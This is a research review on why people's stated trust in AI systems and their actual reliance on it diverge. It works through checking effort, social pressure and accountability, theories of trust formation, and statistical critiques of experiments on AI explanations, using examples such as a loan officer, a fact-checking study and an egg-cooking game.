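When checking takes less effort, the person in the first row starts to check, with no change in trust. The person in the last row trusts the AI much more and still checks everything, because checking takes almost no effort. Real checks also miss some errors. A check that found only half the errors would reduce the first person's loss by just 0.15 on average, so it would be worth making only if the effort came to less than 0.15 on the same scale.

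The rule also helps to explain why correlations between trust and reliance are weak. If a wrong answer means a loss of 1 and checking means a loss of 0.4, the person accepts the answer unchecked whenever p is above 0.6. A rise in trust from 0.59 to 0.61 therefore makes the person stop checking, while a further rise to 0.99 changes nothing. A correlation measures how well a straight line fits the data, and a straight line fits a step badly. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) finds similar jumps in a fuller mathematical model, in which workers choose how thoroughly to check and must redo the task themselves when they find an error. A small change in the ability of the worker or the AI can make the worker switch from doing the task alone to delegating it, with or without checks.

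There is experimental evidence that the effort of checking an AI's answer affects how much people rely on it. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments in which a total of 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Some saw only the AI's answer, and others also saw an explanation they could use to check it. In easy mazes, both groups accepted wrong answers equally often. In harder mazes, where using the explanation took much less effort than solving the maze alone, people with explanations accepted fewer wrong answers. Explanations that were easier to understand reduced overreliance more.

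Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is partly a strategic choice and not an unavoidable flaw in human thinking. The maze results support this, because people with the same kind of AI checked more when checking saved them more work. But the researchers did not study trust, so their experiments do not show whether it stayed the same while reliance changed.

Checking an AI's output can be harder at some times and in some places than in others. *PA-User* (2026), a simulation of people reading AI-generated content, gives each reader a limited amount of effort, and each check uses some of it. A real reader might check an AI's summaries carefully in the morning and accept them unread by late afternoon, without trusting the AI any more than before. But the simulation assumes this behaviour, so it isn't evidence that people act this way. *Alignment Debt* (2025) describes how unreliable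 internet connections, expensive mobile data, paywalls and a lack of local reference works make checking slower and harder in poorer settings. It also cites a survey in which people in emerging economies were more likely to worry about AI's accuracy. People who have more doubts about AI may therefore also find it harder to check.

People can also ignore an AI they trust because its work takes too much effort to check. *The Checking Problem* (2026), an analysis of AI tools in regulated firms, contrasts tasks such as copying details out of documents, where checking takes much less effort than doing the work, with tasks that need judgement, where checking takes nearly as much effort as deciding. If a lawyer needs an hour to assess a contract and 55 minutes to verify an AI's assessment, the AI saves her at most five minutes. If her firm requires a full check, she may well not use the tool, even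 if she thinks it is right 95% of the time.

### Easier to ask

People may also turn to an AI they distrust because asking someone better informed is awkward. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight computer science graduate students for 60 to 75 minutes each. The students compared pairs of explanations of electrical engineering topics, such as what a photodiode is. Each pair had one explanation from a human source and one from an AI, and some explanations were wrong. The students first saw the pairs without source labels, then with correct labels in one round and swapped labels in another. They chose the explanation they preferred, rated their confidence and talked through their reasons.

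The students trusted teaching assistants and instructors more than AI, because these people had taught the subject before and knew where students struggled. But the students said they often avoided asking them, for fear of being a nuisance or looking incompetent. They described AI as shallow, weak at mathematics and prone to making things up, yet they turned to it more. One student said, "I use it way more than I probably should." They used AI because it was always available and nobody would judge them for asking.

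Pal and colleagues argue that trust depends on how competent a source seems, while reliance depends on access and social drawbacks, so the two may operate independently. The interviews fit a weaker claim just as well, that trust affects reliance but embarrassment can outweigh it. Suppose a student thinks a teaching assistant has a 95% chance of giving the right answer and an AI has a 70% chance. If a right answer is worth 1 to the student and the embarrassment of asking in person takes away 0.4, then asking the teaching assistant is worth 0.55 and asking the AI is worth 0.70, so the student asks the AI. If the AI's chance of being right fell to 50%, the student would go to the teaching assistant instead.

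The study relied on students' accounts of their own habits and did not record how often they asked an AI or a teacher. People misremember how often they do things, and students talking to researchers may feel they ought to sound sceptical about AI. All eight were recruited from one subject, through class forums and referrals, so other students may behave differently. Using AI often also doesn't necessarily mean relying on its answers. The interviews suggest a plausible reason why students use an AI they distrust, but they cannot show how common that reason is or how many wrong answers students accept because of it.

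If the students described themselves accurately, warning them that AI makes mistakes would probably change little, because they already believe it. Pal and colleagues suggest making human help less intimidating, for instance with anonymous channels for questions or an AI that helps students work out what to ask a teaching assistant.

### The whole system and the single case

Trust questionnaires usually measure trust in the whole system, while people decide whether to rely on it one case at a time. In Spillner and colleagues' study, for example, participants made 15 separate decisions and then filled in one questionnaire. Someone who trusted the AI on some students but not others had to combine both opinions in the same answers.

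The loan officer may have a similar problem. Suppose that 40 of her 50 applicants have salaried jobs and 10 are self-employed. She thinks the tool is right 95% of the time about the first group and 30% of the time about the second, which averages to 82%. An error counts as a loss of 1 and a check as a loss of 0.1. If she went by the average, she would check every application, because the expected loss from accepting the tool's advice unchecked would be 0.18. Going case by case, she accepts its advice on the 40 salaried applicants, where the expected loss is 0.05, and checks the other 10. When she fills out the staff survey, she may mostly remember the tool's mistakes with self-employed applicants and give it a 2 out of 7. She can therefore distrust the tool as a whole and rely on it for most of her work without contradiction.

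People seem able to trust some parts of an automated system more than others. In a 1992 experiment with a simulated plant, Lee and Moray found that a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it.

A general question about trust also misses differences between the jobs an AI might do. Someone who is glad to hear a chatbot's opinion on a quarrel may refuse to let it write to the other person. After the dilemmas, Park and colleagues described new tasks and asked participants which of the three chatbots, if any, they would use. Participants chose none of them in 12% of cases when they would only consult the chatbot, and in 38% when it would act on their behalf. These choices were hypothetical, so they show willingness to use a chatbot, not actual reliance.

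### Nobody else to ask, and no freedom to refuse

Sometimes the alternative to the AI is no help at all. One student in the interviews called AI "terrible at math" but said it was the only option when stuck at 2 AM. Asking it can be sensible even with very little trust, since a hint that is right half the time may be better than none. But even with no one else to ask, the student does not have to accept the answer, and can test the hint on the problem or wait until morning.

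At work, people may have less freedom to ignore AI they distrust. Suppose the loan officer must justify herself in writing whenever she overrules the tool. She takes all the blame if she overrules it and is wrong, but most of the blame goes to the tool if she follows it and it is wrong. Say the first mistake does her 1 unit of harm and the second 0.3. If she thinks the tool has a 40% chance of being right about an application, her expected harm is 0.18 units from following it (0.6 × 0.3) and 0.40 from overruling it (0.4 × 1), so she follows it even though she believes it is probably wrong.

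There is less evidence for this kind of pressure than for the effects of self-confidence or the effort of checking. Pal and colleagues cite earlier work for the claim that reliance in legal and organisational settings depends more on accountability to others than on measured trust, but they did not test this in their own interviews.

Older research on automation offers firmer evidence about workload. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) found that people with other tasks were worse at noticing failures in a highly reliable system. In an earlier experiment by Thackray and Touchstone (1989), people who only had to monitor the automation caught almost every failure. Later experiments with experienced pilots replicated the 1993 result. Busy people can therefore miss errors without having judged the system trustworthy.

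Workplace rules can also keep people from relying on AI they trust. If a bank requires its officers to check every recommendation from scratch, even an officer who fully trusts the tool won't accept its advice unchecked.

### When is the gap a mistake?

A gap between trust and reliance is reasonable if the person has judged the alternatives and the downsides of each about right. The loan officer who thinks the tool is right 60% of the time and she is right 50% of the time should follow it if both figures are accurate. If she would actually be right 75% of the time, following the tool lowers her accuracy by 15 percentage points. Her colleague makes the opposite mistake if he ignores a tool that is right 85% of the time when he is right only 70% of the time. Both may have judged the tool correctly and misjudged only their own accuracy.

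Accepting an output unchecked is likewise reasonable when the effort of checking outweighs the losses it would prevent. It becomes an error when people overestimate that effort or leave out losses that fall on someone else. A radiologist who skips a check saves time, but a missed tumour harms the patient. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* calculates the worker's benefit and the institution's separately, since a choice can be good for one and bad for the other. Similarly, following bad advice to avoid blame makes sense for the officer but is bad for the bank, which can correct the problem only by changing its rules.

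Students may ask an AI because it is easier than asking a person. This is reasonable if they want a hint they can test, but not if they exaggerate how harshly a teaching assistant would judge them or accept answers they cannot check. In certain cases, people can reasonably rely on a tool they generally distrust, but only if they know which cases it handles well. The loan officer's method would fail if the tool had become worse with salaried applicants and she had not noticed.

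A person who agrees with an AI by coincidence has not relied on it, so the mistake is the researcher's or employer's if they count the agreement as reliance.

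## How does trust in an AI system form?

Theories of trust differ on what people base it on, such as a system's record, its reasoning, its maker or a general habit of trusting. The differences matter most for people who have little basis for judging a system. Suppose researchers ask a crowd worker to judge 20 loan applications with help from a tool like the loan officer's. He has never worked in lending, the applicants are invented, and he earns the same small fee whatever he decides. Like many participants in experiments on AI advice, he is a novice with nothing at stake, and the theories make different predictions about him.

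### Judging the other party

In Mayer and colleagues' model of trust between people in organisations, trust begins with three judgements about the other party. Ability is competence at the task, benevolence is goodwill towards the person who trusts, and integrity is commitment to principles that this person accepts. Together with the person's general readiness to trust others (their propensity to trust), these judgements produce a willingness to be vulnerable. The person acts on that willingness only if it outweighs the risk they see in the situation.

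Ability is specific to a domain. *Relative Importance of Trustworthiness Factors* gives the example of an organisation that keeps precise records but may not store them as data protection law requires. Benevolence and integrity concern motives, which a loan tool does not have, so the theory needs some adjustment for machines. Lee and See adapted it by replacing the three judgements with three kinds of information. Performance is what the system does and how well, process is how it works, and purpose is why its designers built it. Visser and colleagues, following Hoff and Bashir (2015), match performance to ability and treat process and purpose as replacements for benevolence and integrity.

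The loan officer has all three kinds of information. She has seen which borrowers repaid, and she knows that the tool weighs income against existing debts and that the bank bought it to reduce defaults. The crowd worker has no information about performance because he never learns whether the recommendations were right. He may read about the process but can't tell whether it is a good way to assess a borrower, and he can only guess at the purpose.

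Because he has so little to judge the tool by, his answers on a trust questionnaire should depend mostly on his propensity to trust. Two crowd workers with different propensities would report different levels of trust in the same tool, and a better tool would change their answers very little. The model also predicts that he may follow the tool without trusting it much, because he sees no risk in the task and so needs little trust to act. Reported trust and reliance could therefore diverge in such experiments even if every participant behaved as Mayer and colleagues expect.

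### Analysis, analogy and feeling

Lee and See also describe three ways people take in this information. In analysis, a person works through the evidence, as the loan officer does when she counts the tool's mistakes. In analogy, a person carries over a judgement from something similar, for instance by assuming that banking software is generally sound. Feeling is a direct emotional response, such as unease when a screen behaves oddly. People can't depend on analysis alone because they often lack the time and attention it requires.

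The crowd worker lacks the knowledge to analyze the tool properly, and his fixed fee gives him little reason to try, so he probably forms his trust mostly by analogy and feeling. He may still trust the tool more than the loan officer does if he thinks well of software in general.

However, the crowd worker's trust probably won't respond well to differences between systems. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) traces the modern idea of appropriate trust to Lee and See, who related it to calibration and resolution. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what a system can do. It has good resolution when a change in the system's capability produces a clear change in trust. Suppose the crowd worker gives every banking tool a 5 out of 7. If this one happens to be fairly good, his trust is well calibrated, but only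 by luck. If its accuracy fell from 90% to 60%, he would probably still give it a 5, because his rating depends on the type of tool.

### What people bring with them

Hoff and Bashir sort the influences on trust by source. Dispositional trust is a lasting tendency that varies with personality and culture. Situational trust depends on circumstances such as workload and risk. Learned trust comes from experience, including what a person already knew or had heard about the system and what they find out while using it.

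The crowd worker can learn from the instructions, for example, that the tool did well in tests. Once he starts, he learns very little more about it because nobody tells him which recommendations were right, so his trust after 20 applications should be close to his trust before the first. A single questionnaire at the end would therefore mostly measure trust that participants already had or formed from the instructions. Researchers could check this by also asking for a rating at the start.

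### Trust from reasoning and trust from results

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two sources of well-founded trust. Intrinsic trust comes from a system's reasoning. It requires users to understand how the system actually reached its answer, and that reasoning must match their own idea of how to reach such an answer. Extrinsic trust comes from a system's behaviour, such as its test scores or its record of correct answers. Similarly, one patient may trust a doctor because she cites respectable studies for her claims, and another because she has made correct diagnoses for years.

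Intrinsic trust seems to require domain knowledge because an explanation can show users how a system reasons, but they must judge for themselves whether that reasoning is good. Suppose the tool recommends refusing a loan because the applicant opened three credit cards in the past six months. A loan officer has a view on whether this predicts missed payments and how much a steady income should offset it. A crowd worker understands the explanation but has no view on either question. A simpler system would not help him. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a small decision tree, which reaches its answer through a short series of questions. Even if laypeople can follow every step, they cannot gain intrinsic trust in it when the task requires expert knowledge, because they don't know what good reasoning would look like.

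The demand is less strict than it first appears, though. The patient only needs to know that the studies are respectable and agree with what the doctor claims, not to understand them. People also need no training to be suspicious of a program that classifies texts by counting their commas, and the crowd worker could reject a loan tool that considered applicants' favourite colours. But reasoning can be bad without being obviously absurd, so his common sense is more useful for finding reasons to distrust the tool than reasons to trust it.

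Someone who knows nothing about lending can still form extrinsic trust. Jacovi and colleagues list three sources for it: an expert's opinion of the system, its results in real use, and its results on test cases with known answers. To rely on the test results, the user has to trust that the test cases resemble the ones the system will handle later.

For example, suppose the loan officer correctly estimated that her tool is right about 95% of salaried applicants and 30% of self-employed ones. On a test set in which 95% of the applicants are salaried, it would score about 92%. At a branch where half the applicants are self-employed, it would score only about 63%. The crowd worker would accept the 92%, while the loan officer would ask who was in the test. Extrinsic trust therefore still depends on domain knowledge, but that knowledge can come from whoever designs or reviews the test.

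A model's overall accuracy may also not show a user which of its answers to rely on. For Jacovi and colleagues, trusting a model to be correct means being able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. They describe a model that is right only half the time but errs in a pattern that an explanation reveals. If a loan tool were right about 90% of salaried applicants and 10% of self-employed ones, in equal numbers, an officer who knew this could follow it for the first group, do the opposite for the second and be right 90% of the time.

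The crowd worker's trust should therefore respond to a credible accuracy figure but hardly to an accurate explanation of the tool's reasoning. Jacovi and colleagues also hold that trust requires perceived risk, so they would not count his questionnaire answers as trust.

Some researchers call trust in an AI system warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Someone who trusts a tool for its polished interface would trust it just as much if its predictions got worse, so their trust is unwarranted. The tool may well be good, since a developer with a large budget can afford both a polished interface and a good model, but the trust is still unwarranted because the tool's quality didn't cause it. To find out how much of people's trust is warranted, researchers can measure their trust, make the system better or worse, and measure their trust again.

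### Signals people notice

People cannot observe trustworthiness directly, so they infer it from cues. Schlicker and Langer (2021), in *Towards Warranted Trust*, analyse this inference with Brunswik's lens model, a psychological account of how people judge hidden qualities from visible evidence. A judgement is accurate only if the cue is relevant and available, and the person detects it and uses it correctly. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI* (2025) develops these conditions into the Trustworthiness Assessment Model, which also separates perceived trustworthiness from propensity to trust, trust itself and trusting behaviour.

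The crowd worker might meet cues like these:

| Cue | Relevant? | Available? | Does he notice it? | Does he use it correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool ignores missed payments | Yes | Only if an explanation lists the factors | Probably not, as he doesn't know to look for it | No |
| The tool states 55% confidence | Yes, if its confidence matches its accuracy | Only if the screen shows it | Yes | Perhaps |
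| The explanation is fluent and tidy | Barely | Yes | Yes | No, if he takes it as a sign of accuracy |

A novice is most likely to notice fluent writing, which is the least informative cue about accuracy, but other novices might notice something else. In *Trustworthy enough?*, Schlicker, Lechner and colleagues found that people's assessments of medical agents based on language models varied because participants had different benchmarks, standards and naive theories, and looked for and used cues differently. Whether third parties helped develop and test the system also had a crucial influence. A patient can use a known hospital's name as a cue without any medical knowledge.

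*Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (Liao and Sundar, 2022) takes a similar approach, drawing on communication research. In its MATCH model, people judge whether to trust an AI from cues in the content it generates, in features that make the system transparent and in their interactions with it. Because developers can also use cues to deceive, Liao and Sundar ask them to choose cues that are warranted and "expensive", meaning hard for an untrustworthy system to produce. For example, a bad system would have more trouble getting a favourable report from an independent auditor than producing a fluent paragraph, which almost any chatbot can easily do whether its answer is right or wrong.

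Research on persuasion suggests that people tend to examine the substance of a message when they are both able and motivated to, and otherwise rely on superficial cues such as the source's reputation. Domain expertise provides the ability, and real stakes can provide the motivation. The crowd worker has neither, so giving him only one might not be enough. A bonus for correct answers would make him try harder, but he still would not know what to look for.

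If the mere presence of an explanation looks like a sign of competence, cue-based theories predict that novices should trust an explained output more than an unexplained one, even when the explanation is worthless. *Assessing healthy distrust in human-AI interaction* (Peters, Biermeier and Scharlau, 2026) cites an experiment that found something like this. Participants trusted correct advice more than incorrect advice, but their trust also rose when the researchers added randomly generated heatmaps, coloured highlights that appeared to mark the evidence for the answer. Equal trust in explained and unexplained outputs fits better with the idea that novices' reported trust reflects their propensity to trust. It could fit a cue-based theory only if participants overlooked the explanation, saw no sign of quality in it or found reasons for doubt that cancelled out its appeal.

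### Does trust follow performance?

If people learn to trust a system from its performance, their trust should fall when its advice gets worse. Peters and Scharlau (2025) tested this in *Interacting with fallible AI*, which reports four experiments run at Paderborn University and online, with a design close to the one Jacovi and colleagues recommend. In total, 131 people sorted 216 images, first alone and then, on a later day, with advice from what they believed was an AI. Two experiments used abstract shapes, which participants had practised sorting into two types. The other two used pictures of faces and everyday objects, which participants had to classify as real or AI-generated.

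The researchers made up the advice. Each piece had a 90% chance of being right in the first three blocks of 24 images. The chance then fell to 75%, 60% and 45% in the next three blocks and returned to 90% for the last three. Participants rated their trust and their distrust from 1 to 7 at five points during the experiment.

Peters and Scharlau contradict themselves about how trust changed after the advice got worse. In their article's abstract, they report that trust rose and distrust fell. Peters reports the same in *Is a distrust instruction helpful when interacting with a fallible AI?*, a conference abstract on the same research. But in the article's results, discussion and conclusion, Peters and Scharlau report the opposite. The direction matters because a rise in trust would be strong evidence against the idea that people learn trust from performance.

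The statistical tables seem to support a rise in trust. The analysis gives a positive weight to the third rating, which participants made at the end of the bad phase, and the estimate for trust is also positive (0.17). But Peters and Scharlau interpret the signs the opposite way for trust, distrust and how much people said they used the advice. That would be correct if, for example, their data file had the answers in reverse order.

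A fall is also far more plausible. The ratings changed most at the end of the bad phase and then moved back, so a rise would mean that people trusted the AI most when it was at its worst and less once it had improved. Peters (2025) describes a fall in his later doctoral thesis, *Healthy Distrust in the Context of Artificial Intelligence*, and again in Paderborn University's press release *AI study shows*. The rise reported in the two abstracts is probably a mistake.

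In Peters and Scharlau's study, trust appears to have fallen when the advice got worse and mostly recovered when it improved. Peters and Scharlau conclude that it did not recover, which would fit the old finding that trust is easy to lose and hard to gain. They rely on a near-zero estimate for the comparison between the third rating and the last two, but this comparison overlaps with another in the same model, so the estimate does not measure that difference on its own. Combining all the estimates with their weights gives the average rating at each of the five points, and these averages show participants regaining about three quarters of the trust they had lost. This calculation assumes that the researchers entered the weights directly into their model, which the published margins of error support.

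Instructions given beforehand seem to have mattered less. The researchers told all participants that the AI had done very well in a validation test, but told about half of them to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to use its advice. The cautioned group accepted 77% of the advice and the other group 78%, with no clear difference in reported trust. Peters suggests that participants' experience of the advice may have outweighed the instruction. They may instead have forgotten the warning, which they received only once, at the start.

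In these experiments, participants with higher average trust had higher agreement rates (r = 0.37) and switch rates (r = 0.43). Both correlations are higher than the 0.25 in the student-dropout experiment. One likely reason is that 216 decisions give a much less noisy measure of reliance than 15, although combining four different experiments may also have increased the variation between people. More trusting participants gained more from right advice and lost more from wrong advice, so higher trust went with following the AI more often rather than with better judgment about when to follow it.

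These participants differed from the crowd worker in two ways. The three best performers won a bonus, which was 40 euros in the laboratory. Peters thinks this gave the task some stakes, but not high ones. Participants also had some skill at the task. Their average score without advice corresponds to about 68% correct, assuming they did not favour one answer over the other.

That skill matters because Peters and Scharlau describe feedback only for the practice trials. In the main task, participants could detect bad advice only by comparing it with their own judgement. If a person's errors are unrelated to the AI's, the number of disagreements to expect in a block of 24 images depends on how good each of them is:

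| AI's accuracy | Person who guesses (50%) | Average participant (68%) | Expert (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12.0 | 8.5 | 3.4 |
| 75% | 12.0 | 9.8 | 6.6 |
| 60% | 12.0 | 11.1 | 9.8 |
| 45% | 12.0 | 12.4 | 13.1 |

When the AI's accuracy first fell, from 90% to 75%, an average participant would have seen only about one more disagreement per block. This may be why Peters and Scharlau found no clear change in trust until accuracy had fallen further. For an expert, the number of disagreements would have nearly doubled straight away. Someone who can only guess, as the crowd worker might with loans, disagrees with the AI about 12 times per block however inaccurate it becomes, so without feedback they cannot tell how well it is performing.

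## Why do explanations often leave trust unchanged in online experiments?

Many online experiments are too small to detect the modest effect that explanations may have on reported trust, so a finding of equal trust is often weak evidence that explanations have no effect. Some experiments also give everyone another way to check the AI, or use questionnaires full of items whose answers an explanation could hardly change. Participants' lack of expertise and stakes may matter too, but an experiment can't show this if all its participants are novices with nothing to lose.

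### Checking claims about scones and windmills

Warren and colleagues tested what explanations add to an AI's verdict in a fact-checking experiment. They recruited 208 native English speakers through Prolific and paid each £4.50 for about half an hour's work. Participants imagined that their job was to publish assessments of claims, for example that a scone can contain a third of a person's recommended daily calories. For each of eight claims, they saw a medium-sized language model's verdict of true or false, based on two short documents, and its certainty as a percentage. Participants had five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

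The researchers chose the claims so that the AI was right about four and wrong about four. Its stated certainty was above 50% for two of the right verdicts and two of the wrong ones, so the percentage was no help in deciding which verdicts to believe.

Each of the three groups also read a different text. One claim was that a windmill could spin until it fell apart without generating as much energy as it took to build. The AI judged this false, with 31% certainty. The first group read an explanation of the verdict, which was that the claim came from a misrepresented quote. According to the original passage, a windmill on a good site could generate that much energy in three years or less. The second group read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, which listed phrases in the documents that had raised or lowered its certainty. The third group read only a sentence repeating the verdict and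 the percentage.

People in all three groups could open the two documents on the same screen. In a trial run, the task was to say whether each claim was true or false. Volunteers could do this without the AI's help, and the first three concentrated on the documents and largely ignored the AI. The researchers therefore changed the task to a decision about using the AI's verdict and added the time limit.

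| | Explanation of the verdict | Explanation of the AI's uncertainty | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness of the explanation (1 to 5) | 3.88 | 3.80 | 3.32 |
| Usefulness for the decision (1 to 7) | 5.12 | 4.98 | 4.70 |
| Decisions in which people said they used the explanation | 61% | 59% | 34% |
| Right verdicts used | 76% | 71% | 73% |
| Wrong verdicts used | 39% | 32% | 36% |
| Reported trust (10 to 50) | 33.9 | 33.4 | 32.0 |

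Participants rated both kinds of explanation about half a standard deviation more helpful than the bare restatement, and said they used them far more often. But the groups did not differ significantly in reported trust, confidence in their decisions, or use of the AI's verdicts. The explanations also didn't make people noticeably better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. In every group, people used right verdicts 37 to 39 percentage points more often than wrong ones.

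Participants used 63% of the verdicts the AI gave with high certainty and 47% of those it gave with low certainty, so they were paying attention to what it told them, even though its stated certainty was useless as a guide. This comparison was easier to make than the one between groups because every participant saw both high and low certainty percentages.

### A misplaced decimal point

Warren and colleagues compared trust across the three groups and reported F(2, 205) = .091, p = .40. F compares the variation between the group averages with the variation between people in the same group. The p-value is the chance of getting an F at least that large if explanations made no difference. The two reported figures don't match, because an F of 0.091 would give a p-value of 0.91. A p-value of 0.40 corresponds to an F of 0.91.

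The group averages show that the F of 0.091 is the wrong figure. To produce it, trust scores would need a standard deviation of about 27 points. That is impossible on a scale from 10 to 50, where the standard deviation can't be much more than 20 even if half the participants give the lowest possible score and half the highest. An F of 0.91 implies a standard deviation of about 8.6 points, which is quite ordinary. The decimal point in F must have been misplaced, and Sun's thesis repeats the error.

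The difference was still not significant after the correction, but the correction gives the standard deviation, which neither text does, so the size of the difference can be calculated. People who saw an explanation of the verdict reported 1.9 points more trust than people who saw none, or about 0.22 standard deviations. For the explanation of uncertainty, the difference was 1.4 points, or 0.16 standard deviations.

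### Trust under another name

In the revised version of the paper, reprinted in Sun's thesis, the researchers relabel the trust questionnaire as a measure of "subjective reliance", although the statements and scores are the same. Their only stated reason is that they interpret the scales as essentially measuring subjective reliance on the AI's output.

They also changed their definitions. In the first version, from January 2026, they defined trust as a willingness or intent to rely on another party or system. In the revised version, they define reliance that way, and trust as a willingness to give the benefit of the doubt. They cite the same article by Kaplan and colleagues (2020) both times. The new label therefore comes from a new definition, not new data. They also use it inconsistently, since they still write in their main results that explanations had no effect on "trust judgments".

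The label matters because a questionnaire about subjective reliance would show only that explanations left people's stated willingness to use the AI about the same, not whether explanations affect trust. But neither label suits the whole questionnaire. Four statements are about depending on the AI, while the rest cover competence, honesty and the developers' intentions, which closely resemble ability, integrity and benevolence in Mayer and colleagues' model. Separate scores for the two sets would have been more informative than a new name for the total.

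In the revised version, the researchers suggest they found no difference because access to the documents made up for the differences between the explanations. They don't attribute the result to participants' lack of expertise or vulnerability, though they recommend further studies with domain experts, who may respond to explanations differently from crowd workers. They mention stakes when they discuss why participants read so many documents and how people interpret a percentage of certainty.

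### How small an effect could the experiment detect?

Warren and colleagues calculated that 207 participants would give them a 90% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. If the real effect of explanations on trust is small, they would probably have missed it.

The smallest difference between two groups that an experiment can reliably detect depends on the number of people in each group, n. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm. The smallest difference they can detect on those terms, in standard deviations, is roughly:

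(1.96 + 0.84) × √(2 / n)

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% power, and they add up to 2.80. With 69 people in each group, √(2 / 69) is 0.17, and 2.80 × 0.17 is about 0.48. A difference of 0.48 standard deviations is about 4 points on this questionnaire.

| People in each group | Smallest difference detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|
| 35 | 0.67 standard deviations |
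| 69 | 0.48 |
| 175 | 0.30 |
| 393 | 0.20 |

The explanations raised helpfulness ratings by about half a standard deviation, which is about the smallest effect an experiment of this size can detect. The difference in trust was less than half as large. To detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations reliably, the experiment would have needed nearly six times as many people in each group.

Suppose that 100 banks each test a loan tool on 69 officers who see explanations and 69 who don't, and that explanations raise trust by 0.2 standard deviations at every bank. About 22 of the banks will find a significant difference, and the rest will report that explanations made no difference. Someone who counted the reports would conclude that explanations usually don't raise trust, even though they raised it equally at every bank.

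A non-significant result therefore doesn't show that two groups are equal. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the verdict group and the group without explanations runs from about −1.0 to 4.8 points. Explanations of the verdict may have lowered trust slightly, left it unchanged or raised it by more than half a standard deviation. To show that explanations make practically no difference, researchers would have to decide beforehand the largest difference they would consider negligible, then collect enough data for the whole interval to fall within that limit. If they chose 0.2 standard deviations, or 1.7 points, the interval from this experiment would extend well beyond it.

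The same caution applies to the student-dropout experiment, where Spillner and colleagues found no main effect of explanations. Several inconclusive results don't prove that there is no effect, especially if researchers only count how many were significant. Combining the sizes of the differences would be better.

### Trust rises in an egg-cooking game

In one larger comparison, people did report more trust when they had explanations. In *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do*, Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025) asked 213 people on Prolific to produce soft-boiled eggs with a simulated cooking machine. An AI recommended settings such as the egg's starting temperature and the altitude, but some of its recommendations were slightly off. Participants adjusted the settings and had up to five attempts at each egg. After each attempt, they learned whether the egg was undercooked,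 overcooked or perfect.

Everyone cooked three eggs without explanations and then three more with them. Depending on the group, the explanations were a bar chart, a list of rules or a short text. Average trust rose significantly, from 58.6 to 61.2 points, and the format made no significant difference.

The rise of 2.6 points is about 0.26 standard deviations, close to the 0.22 for explanations of the verdict in the fact-checking experiment. Only the first was significant, largely because Chakraborty and colleagues compared each person with themselves. Some people give high trust ratings to almost everything, which adds noise to a comparison between groups but mostly cancels out when the same people answer twice. If people's two scores correlated at 0.70, for instance, an experiment with 213 people could reliably detect a change as small as 0.15 standard deviations.

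However, the design has a serious weakness, because the eggs with explanations always came second. By then participants had practised, and no group cooked all six eggs without explanations to show how much practice alone would change their trust. Participants also cooked 54% of the eggs perfectly in the second half, up from 29% in the first, and people who are doing well may think better of the system advising them.

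Some of the detailed scores also suggest that explanations were not the only cause. On the trust questionnaire, scores for familiarity with similar systems rose from 2.1 to 2.4 on a 5-point scale, but people might well feel more familiar with a system after using it for longer, whether or not it explains anything. Scores for propensity to trust, meant to measure a person's general readiness to trust, also rose, from 2.8 to 3.0, although a few hints about eggs should have little effect on that trait.

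The explanations were also unusual because they included better advice. For an ostrich egg, the AI recommended a yolk temperature of 63 degrees, while the correct value was 62. The explanation told participants to set the temperature between 61 and 62. This helps someone cook the egg but doesn't explain why the AI recommended 63. Participants may have trusted the AI more because its advice improved, rather than because they understood it better.

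In an earlier study, *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?* (2021), Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues found that telling people the outcomes of predictions increased their reliance on an AI more reliably than making the AI interpretable did. Participants in the egg game received feedback in both halves, so feedback alone can't account for the rise in trust, but the feedback was much more encouraging in the second half.

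### Explanations that are too long

An explanation can also make people think less of a system. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) studied programs that choose their actions based on stored beliefs, desires and intentions. Such a program can list every consideration behind an action, or only those that explain why it chose that action over another.

Suppose an office robot fetches its own staff card on the way to the kitchen for coffee. The full explanation has six parts: the robot wanted kitchen coffee, it had its own card, a staff card was available, a colleague with a coffee machine was out, it preferred its own card to someone else's, and it preferred kitchen coffee to coffee from a shop. If someone asks why it didn't borrow another person's card, the contrastive explanation has only two parts: it had its own card and preferred to use it.

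Winikoff's participants, also from Prolific, read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, each in three situations. One group read full explanations, another read contrastive explanations, and a third read none. On a 5-point scale, median trust in the two systems was 3.5 and 3.67 with contrastive explanations, and 3.33 and 3.5 with none. With full explanations it was 3.0 for one system and 3.17 for the other, but the paper is inconsistent about which figure belongs to which system.

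People who read contrastive explanations trusted the system significantly more than people who read full ones, but neither group differed significantly from the group without explanations. In two of the six situations, people who read full explanations were less confident that the system had done the right thing than people who read no explanation. Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations put people off. The paper also cites an experiment by Kaptein and colleagues in which explanations made people less likely to follow a system's recommendations.

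If some explanations raise trust and others lower it, studies of whether explanations in general raise trust will get inconsistent results. An experiment that combined the two groups given explanations might have found no difference from the third group, even if one kind of explanation had raised trust and the other had lowered it. The random heatmaps that Peters and colleagues mention raised trust without containing any information, while a complete and accurate list of reasons may have lowered it.

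The experiment had only about 35 people in each group, so it could reliably detect only differences of at least about two thirds of a standard deviation. Winikoff also excluded 27 people, about a fifth of those who had passed the attention checks, because their answers to a short trust question and a longer questionnaire disagreed too much. Removing careless answers is sensible, but some of these people may have been unsure, and the exclusion depended on their answers about trust, which the experiment was measuring.

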